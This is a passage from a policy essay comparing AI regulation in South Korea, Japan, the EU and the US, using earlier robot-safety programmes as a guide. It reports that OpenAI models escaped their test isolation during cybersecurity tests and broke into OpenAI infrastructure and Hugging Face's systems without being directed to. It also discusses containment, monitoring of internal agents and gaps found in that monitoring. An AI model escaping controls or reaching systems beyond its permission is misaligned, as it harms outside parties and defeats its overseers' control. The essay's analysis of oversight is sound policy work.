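| Tell users that a product uses AI, and label what it generates | Providers of generative AI; notice also for high-impact AI | A fine for failing to notify users |
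| Find and reduce risks throughout a model's life, watch for incidents, and report to the ministry | Operators of models above a computing threshold | An order to comply, then a fine for ignoring the order |
| Keep a risk plan, explain results, protect users, keep humans in charge and keep records | Operators of high-impact AI | An order to comply, then a fine for ignoring the order |
| Assess the effect on people's basic rights | Operators of high-impact AI | Nothing, because they only have to "endeavor" to do it |
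| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Large foreign companies | A fine |

"High-impact" AI means AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in one of the fields the Act lists, such as nuclear plants, medical devices, hiring, loans and grading schoolchildren. Like the definition of a personal-care robot, this one depends on use. An AI system inside a medical robot would count, but a talking companion for older people at home probably would not, and its maker might then have to do little more than tell users that they were dealing with AI.

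Public agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have gone through the voluntary assessment of basic rights. The robot charter offered no such incentive. It could work well for companies that sell to the state, but it gives other companies no reason to do the assessment.

The second duty in the table is the one aimed at frontier AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials regarded it as the first legal safety obligation anywhere for such systems. That claim is questionable, because the European Union's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models had started to apply the previous August.

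### The 10^26 threshold

South Korea uses the amount of computing that goes into training to decide which frontier models to regulate. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the safety duties apply to systems whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for extra duties at a tenth of that, 10^25.

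Lawmakers like this measure because a company knows the number before it releases the model, and a small firm will never come near the threshold. But the number is a weaker guide to a model's ability than it used to be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many used "considerably less" and that the count includes the later stages of training.

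A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have passed the threshold. The Korean duties may therefore cover the strongest models but miss slightly weaker ones, some of which would have been the best in the world a few months earlier.

The gap will grow if training keeps getting more efficient. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A far more capable successor could still fall outside the law. The ministry could lower the threshold by decree, but would have to do so repeatedly.

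It is also hard to check which models the law covers. Kaplan notes that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would misjudge which models are covered. The ministry can demand a company's records only if it already suspects the company of a breach.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but observes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

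In South Korea, a model below the threshold still falls under the high-impact rules once somebody uses it to screen job applicants or run a water plant. Those rules deal with harm in a particular use, so they do little about a model that causes damage during testing, before it has any customers.

### Fines and the grace period

The largest administrative fine under the AI Basic Act is ₩30 million, or about $21,000. That is less than the largest fine in the robot law's old chapter on investment companies. In the EU, a company that breaks the rules for high-risk AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide sales, whichever is greater.

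Even the small fines have not started. In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised companies a grace period of at least a year. Some critics wanted the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused and offered flexible enforcement instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). By the day before the Act took effect in January 2026, the grace period covered investigations as well as fines (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). It lasts until January 2027 at the earliest.

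Some delay in penalties was fair. The final decree and the five guidelines explaining the duties came out only as the Act took effect, according to Chambers' legal guide *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. It would have been harsh to punish a company in February for misreading a guideline issued in late January.

But pausing investigations has a bigger drawback than pausing fines, because an inspector who visits a company without fining it still learns which duties are unclear and which ones companies are ignoring. The ministry gave up much of that knowledge for a year, which is a long time in this field. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

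The National Assembly passed an amendment on December 31, 2025 that renamed the Act's main coordinating body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee and widened its mandate, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The IAPP article treats the new name as a move from oversight to growth. That may be right, but the division of powers matters more. The science ministry funds training data and data centers, and it also drafts the detailed rules, investigates companies and issues the orders. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told reporters in August that success in the AI race depends on getting AI into use as well as on developing it. An official who wants AI developed and used has a reason to be lenient with the companies that can do it.

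Critics disagree about whether the Act favors promotion or safety. ITIF thinks its "blunt regulatory mandates" endanger its promotion of AI. Yang finds that it combines the European concern for rights with the American concern for industry and gives somewhat more weight to industry. The fines and the grace period make Yang's view more convincing, although a small firm could find the paperwork expensive even if it were never fined.

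### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. As its title indicates, the law promotes AI research, development and use. It set up a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required the headquarters to write a national AI plan.

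Under the law, businesses should try to actively use AI to become more efficient, and they must cooperate with the government's measures, but there are no fines for those that don't. The government can study cases in which AI has damaged people's rights and offer the company involved guidance or advice. It cannot use this law to take a product off the market, although Japan's older laws on privacy, copyright and product liability still apply.

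Officials had two main arguments for a law like this. Japanese people and companies were using AI less, and investing less in it, than those in other rich countries. Officials also thought that existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most harms, and that new duties might scare off the companies Japan wanted to attract. METI had reasoned similarly about robots in 2006.

Japan's cabinet adopted the plan in December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and to raise the share of the population using AI to 50% and eventually to 80%. This usage target is better than the 80% target in the 2015 robot strategy, which measured only people's opinions. But neither target measures whether the technology benefits anyone, and neither has a matching target for accidents or complaints.

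One advantage of Japan's approach over South Korea's is that Japan can revise a guideline within weeks if a new kind of model appears, while South Korea needs a new decree to change its 10^26 threshold. The difference between the two countries may be small for companies that take government advice seriously, but Japan has only its other laws and persuasion to influence those that don't.

### New targets for robots

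Both governments have returned to robots, now under the term "physical AI", which means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. The term is broad enough to include cars, as was METI's old definition of a robot.

South Korea's industry ministry issued its fourth five-year robot plan in January 2024, as the robot law requires. The plan aims for a domestic robot industry worth more than ₩20 trillion by 2030, up from ₩5.6 trillion in 2021, and for a million robots in use across the economy. In April 2025 the ministry brought companies and universities into an alliance meant to make South Korea a leader in humanoid robots by 2030.

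| Korean target | Year it was for | Yearly growth it needed |
|---|---|---|
| ₩30 trillion of production | 2013 | Not comparable |
| ₩100 trillion | 2020 | About 61%, from 2007 |
| More than ₩20 trillion | 2030 | About 15%, from 2021 |

The ministry has learned from the earlier forecasts. Its figure for 2030 is a third smaller than the one the government missed in 2013, and it starts from actual sales. Growth of 15% a year for nine years is ambitious but not absurd. The hope for humanoid robots looks more like the old forecasts, because it again concerns a product that hardly anyone has bought.

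In March 2026 METI set a bolder target for Japan, 30% of the world market for physical AI by 2040. The target has the same defect as South Korea's goal of 15% of the world robot market by 2013. Nobody knows how large the market will be or what it will include, so a later official could reach 30% by choosing a suitable definition. Japan does start from a stronger position than it did with home robots in 2001, because its companies make a large share of the world's industrial robots. The technology has also improved in the areas where the robots of 2006 fell short, such as speech and vision.

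Neither target is paired with a safety target. For example, neither government has promised that limits on how hard a humanoid may bump into an older person will be in place by the time it expects people to buy one.

### Late standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act set duties first and left technical detail for later, the reverse of Japan's approach. Providers of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets welfare, must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and allow human oversight. The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. Lawmakers relied on technical standards for that, as they had for machines.

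The process was supposed to work like this:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for each duty. It did so in May 2023, before the Act was final.
2. The standards bodies deliver by the end of April 2025.
3. The Commission cites the standards in the *Official Journal*, which gives them the same legal effect as the standards for machinery.
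4. The duties for most high-risk uses start on August 2, 2026, after companies have had time to adapt.

The second step failed because the standards bodies missed the deadline, and it became clear during 2025 that they would not have a full set ready in time for companies to use it. Two years was always optimistic, given that NEDO's project had taken five years for robots, which are easier to test than AI systems.

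In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties. Under its proposal, a transition period would begin when the standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties for most high-risk uses moved 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices moved a year, to August 2, 2028.

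Fixed dates were the better choice. Many of the experts on standards committees work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. If the duties could not begin until the standards were finished, those companies would have had a reason to delay the work. With fixed dates, a delay means those companies have no guidance when the duties begin.

It is less clear that the EU needed to delay the duties at all. The standards were never compulsory, so a company could have shown another way that it met the law. Large companies would have managed this. Smaller ones had a stronger case for delay, because they can't afford to invent a method for measuring bias and then defend it before an authority that has never assessed one. But a person whom a faulty system rejects for a job in early 2027 gets less protection than the Act originally provided, even though they have no influence over how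 fast the standards committee works.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, began to apply on schedule in August 2025 because lawmakers had not made them wait for standards. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, with comments from companies and others, that companies could use to show that they complied. The code came out about two months late, but before the rules began to apply. A code is quicker to write than a standard because national standards bodies don't have to agree to it. It is also vaguer, and a company that signs it has more freedom to decide what counts as a serious risk.

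National authorities can order a dangerous high-risk system off the market once the rules for such systems apply, and the Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model since August 2026. The Commission also runs the EU's plans to build up its AI industry, so it has the same two jobs as the Korean science ministry, though it shares the second with 27 governments.

### The US Commerce Department as promoter and gatekeeper

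The United States has no general AI statute, and its government spent 2025 removing the rules it did have. In a short history of federal policy, Koonin describes how the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025 and adopted a "light touch" to favor innovation. The administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI.

The Commerce Department promotes American technology abroad. Its International Trade Administration publishes *South Korea AI Basic Act*, which helps American companies sell AI in South Korea by advising them to check the new rules before they launch. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that tests frontier models for the government, and administers export controls, which can prevent foreigners from obtaining a product.

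In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House began drafting an order on frontier models. The industry objected, mainly because the order would slow American companies in the race with China, but also because a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. According to Lawfare, the president's staff canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders.

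President Trump signed a weaker version of the draft order on June 2. It asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft, and assigned the review mainly to security agencies instead of CAISI. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The same section creates a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a licensing system would need.

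Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce used a different law to apply export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The models returned on July 1.

On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

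Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. He reasons that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat a request as optional. That inference is reasonable, but there is only one case of a company holding back a model at the government's request, and OpenAI, which described the talks as part of a continuing relationship, might have agreed anyway.

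The system also lacks most of the protections that make a normal license tolerable, such as published criteria, a known decision-maker and a right to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a company may share a model with other governments. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the export-control letter to Anthropic "standardless". He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis of an outside assessment and with protection against political favoritism.

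METI's two jobs made it look too friendly to robot makers. In June, by contrast, Commerce stopped a leading American product within days. This suggests that a promoter can act firmly when it sees a threat to national security. It is much weaker evidence of how Commerce would treat a model that was merely unreliable or bad for its users, since Commerce shares in the companies' success. Without a published standard, a department that wants to help an industry can be too soft on one company and too hard on another, and outsiders cannot tell which it is being.

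### Auditors before standards

In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is carrying it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

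On December 3 the task force and the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

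Auditors are therefore due to start work before the standards are ready. Japan's Safety Engineering Laboratory also lacked a standard when it appraised a service robot in 2005. An early auditor can still be useful by finding out how a company really works. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and without a standard the two will have to decide between themselves what counts as a pass.

A coalition of consumer and AI safety groups had objected to this approach before the agreement. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and its co-signers asked for enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits. They accepted that the companies' voluntary promises had brought some progress, but added that such promises go only as far as the companies allow.

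### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would replace the improvised system with a law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
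|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms an outsider, and let CAISI require limits on how fast abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The Act has one Republican supporter, and the other two bills have none so far.

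The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for compulsory tests before release, concludes that such a requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to enforce it. It also questions the plan to create a private assessment industry. With only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent. JQA was close to the robot makers it certified, and a private assessor with only about five possible customers would depend on each of them even more.

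The weakest part of the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model before finishing the standards for justifying that decision, which is roughly the situation the bill is meant to end.

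### When the rules are late

A ministry can announce a market long before anyone can write good rules for it. This problem delayed ISO 13482, and each government addresses it differently.

| | Who promotes | Who writes the detailed rules | Who can stop a product | What happens if the rules are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's care robots | METI | Makers, laboratories and ISO | Authorities under general product law | Companies sell without a specific standard |
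| South Korea's AI | Science ministry | The same ministry | The same ministry, by an order after an investigation | The duties apply, without fines |
| Japan's AI | Cabinet headquarters | The same headquarters, as guidelines | Nobody under the AI law | Little changes, because no duty depends on them |
| EU high-risk AI | Commission and member states | Standards bodies | National authorities | Lawmakers postpone the duties |
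| US frontier AI | White House and Commerce | Officials, in an unpublished framework, and companies | Commerce, through export controls | Officials decide case by case |

In every row except the last, the company may keep selling while it waits for the rules. This mattered little for care robots, because hardly anyone was buying them. For AI, a 16-month delay or a one-year grace period covers products that employers and hospitals already use. The American system is the only one in which a company has lost sales because rules came late, and companies there also have the least idea what they did wrong.

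South Korea's form of delay weakens the law least. Companies there have had a legal duty since January 2026 and know what it is, even if nobody will fine them yet. In the EU, the duty does not apply until the new date. The Korean ministry could improve its approach by ending the pause in investigations before the pause in fines.

### Why governments promote first

The most common reason is competition. Korean and Japanese officials worry about becoming dependent on American and Chinese models, much as NEDO worried about European robot certifiers. American officials worry about China. RANE thinks limits on releasing and exporting American models could let Chinese companies get ahead of American ones, both in developing models and in selling them abroad.

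Officials also argue that they can't write sensible rules for a technology nobody has used. This was largely true of home robots in 2006. The argument is weaker for AI in 2026, because regulators can learn from years of wide use, but it still applies to abilities that first appear in a new model.

A more practical reason is that promotion is easier. A minister can quickly announce a data center or a target for 2040, and companies will welcome it. Safety rules need testers, measurements and agreement on what is acceptable, and they produce no visible project for a minister to open. It therefore helps to make promotion depend on safety work, as South Korea does when it gives assessed products priority in public purchasing.

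Governments should take the fear of losing a race seriously, but they should compare it with how long a check actually delays a release. When the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the general release came 12 days after the limited one. Mythos and Fable were unavailable for 19 days after an abrupt order that was not based on a published standard. A review with clear criteria might well take less time than that, because a company could prepare for it while still training the model.

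## How far the robot programs are a guide to frontier AI

Japan and South Korea prepared for a mass market in home robots that never came. Frontier AI already has a mass market, and private companies fund its development. It is also changing much faster than robots did. Because of these differences, only some lessons from the robot programs apply to frontier AI.

### Forecasts that missed in opposite directions

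The Japan Robot Association's forecast for Japan's 2010 robot market was more than three times the market's actual size. Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

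| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for one of them in September 2026 |

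Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do, whereas the robot forecasters predicted what people would buy, so revenue is the fairest comparison. Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue, but by much less than the researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Officials could therefore badly underestimate what the models can do and still be about right on how soon the economy will change.

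The robot forecasts were also for nine and 24 years ahead, whereas Todd mostly scored forecasts for the next year or two. Some well-known AI predictions have failed in the same way as the robot forecasts. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five predictions as settled, and only one had come true. The failures included a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site selects the most publicized predictions, so its tally is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

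In both fields, people with something to sell leaned toward optimism. Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, independent forecasters' scenario of very fast progress, was also somewhat early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later at about 75%.

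Tripling a company leader's timetable would therefore have been cautious enough for AI, but not for robots. In 2009 a METI panel predicted that care robots would be in Japanese homes within five years. Tripling that timetable gives 2024, when the International Federation of Robotics recorded only 536 home care robots sold worldwide.

It is safest for lawmakers to avoid tying rules to a forecast date. A home-robot law timed for the market predicted for 2010 would have had little to regulate, and an AI law timed for the researchers' forecast of 2054 would have come 28 years late. A rule can instead take effect when a model reaches a certain ability or a product reaches a certain number of users. This works whether forecasts are too early or too late, so the lesson holds for both AI and robots.

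Of the two triggers, use is the weaker one for frontier AI. It suited South Korea's outdoor robots, which were unlikely to hit anyone before they went outdoors. But a model can do damage during testing, before a rule that starts with the first sale would cover it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

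Companies already use triggers based on ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

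### Private money

NEDO could tell robot makers to follow METI's safety guideline because it was paying them. The largest AI companies do not need a ministry's money. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. That total, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, is about 10,000 times what Japan's national government had invested in care-robot research by 2018.

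Frontier AI companies can also use revenue from sales to buy more computing power, which helps them build better models and sell more. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. South Korea's networked home robot program had no such income and stopped when the government abolished the ministry behind it, but no ministry could stop frontier AI by closing a program.

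Conditions on grants therefore do not transfer from robots to frontier AI. A government has to attach its conditions to something AI companies need more than grants, such as permission to sell or export a model. South Korea's preference for assessed AI products in public purchasing is a milder version of this, and its effect on a company depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from the state.

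The robot programs are a much better guide to public funding for the tests themselves. NEDO's safety project cost slightly more than a year's sales of all Japan's non-industrial robots. A project that large relative to the combined annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost over $100 billion. No government needs to spend that much, because the cost of developing a test does not rise with sales, but even a thousandth of it would pay for many skilled testers. The companies may welcome such funding, since OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

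### Five years for a standard

NEDO's project took five years, and ISO was still working on the second edition of ISO 13482 almost five years after starting it. How much AI changes in about five years depends on how fast the leading companies make progress. In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an estimate of that pace for one of them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

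The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

These rates make it possible to restate a delay as years of progress at the earlier pace.

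| Delay | At 1.1 times the old pace | At 1.4 | At 1.9 | At 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's grace period, one year | 1.1 years | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| The EU's postponement, 16 months | 1.5 years | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| NEDO's safety project, five years | 5.5 years | 7 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

The 1.4 column is probably the best guide for a law that covers every developer. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

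The table also assumes a constant pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so better models could speed up research further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case a five-year standard would be useless.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and human labor to hold back AI progress, before counting any help from AI itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on those tasks may not carry over to messier work.

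Experts' forecasts had again been too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

ISO 13482's procedure of listing hazards, reducing them in order and collecting evidence is still usable after 12 years because it does not depend on a particular design. Specific numbers go out of date faster. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations missed some leading models in the year it took effect. Lawmakers could put the duties in a lasting statute that also names who decides disputes, and leave tests and thresholds to a body that can revise them within weeks. An international standard is the wrong place for those numbers because national standards bodies have to vote on every edition.

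### Deciding when a model has crossed a threshold

A trigger based on ability works only if someone can measure the ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold has two parts. First, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or the company must expect it to become that fast. Second, AI must be a plausible cause.

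In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

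METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days later, the company declared that it had crossed the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

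Because the rule uses the word "expect", it still depends on forecasting, which it was supposed to avoid. This is a much smaller problem than relying on the 2001 robot table, because the forecasters have internal data and look only a short way ahead. But Anthropic writes the threshold, holds the data and decides whether it has crossed. A robot maker has a similar advantage when it chooses its product's category by stating an intended use. When the evidence points to 1.97 and the limit is 2, somebody outside the company should decide.

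Measuring AI capabilities is also becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the abilities that matter most for AI research. For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A regulator could not have told from this estimate whether the model had passed a 24-hour limit.

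A public body enforcing a threshold law would need money to keep building harder tests. It would also need a rule for unclear results. The cautious rule is to treat a model as over the limit if the plausible range of its results includes the limit. This would give companies a reason to help improve the tests.

### Hazards nobody can list in full

Physical limits make robot safety easier. If the motor of a 150-kilogram robot cannot drive it faster than 0.8 meters per second, the robot's kinetic energy on a level floor never exceeds 48 joules, whatever its software does. An engineer can then measure the force of a collision at that speed. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. The damage it can do depends on the knowledge it contains, the requests people make and the other systems it can reach.

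The UK government warned in an early paper on frontier AI safety that new abilities and risks can appear while companies develop and release a model. The designer of a fetching robot does not usually have to worry that the next version will have unexpected new abilities.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. ISO requires robot designers to look for hazards beyond its standard list, and the list includes a category for wrong decisions that can cover almost anything. AI developers can list many hazards too. An obvious one is a model breaking out of its test environment, and OpenAI had controls against this before the Hugging Face incident. It was presumably harder to predict how the models would get out and where they would go.

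OpenAI's response looks a little like the rules for factory robots, under which employers use fences because they cannot rely on the robot to avoid people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protection on release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The damage a model can do in 35 seconds is harder to work out than a robot's braking distance.

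According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

ISO ranks designing the danger out first and protective measures, such as containment and monitoring, second. Developers can't yet reliably design the danger out of frontier models, and ISO's order is still useful because it makes this weakness obvious. A company that has skipped the first step should need much stronger evidence that its protective measures work.

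*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power, also advises developers to start early, doing risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

A complete hazard list and a single test before sale would not work for frontier AI. Developers have to look for hazards repeatedly, during training, before release and after release. They also need to report accidents and near misses, since these may be the first sign of a hazard nobody had listed. The kind of injury logs that METI planned but did not set up would be more valuable for AI than for robots.

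### Test centers and safety cases

At Tsukuba, competing robot makers brought their machines to one center with the same equipment, whereas frontier AI companies mostly produce their own evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky something is. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

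Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A robot maker following ISO 13482 also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But it could ask JQA to certify that its robot met the standard, while frontier developers have no equivalent standard.

The nearest substitute is an outside evaluator working inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. OpenAI has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, and for cooling-off periods. Such conflicts are a concern because the field is small. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with the company and turned down an offer, and a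 colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

Evaluators have been willing to criticize the companies that give them access. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, it found that the company's survey of how staff used its models was too small and its questions too coarse. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that in three weeks METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

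Their weakness is that the company controls what they see and may publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions included details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration might last. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

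Although NEDO's participants also signed secrecy pledges, another laboratory could buy a certified robot and repeat the collision test, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis.

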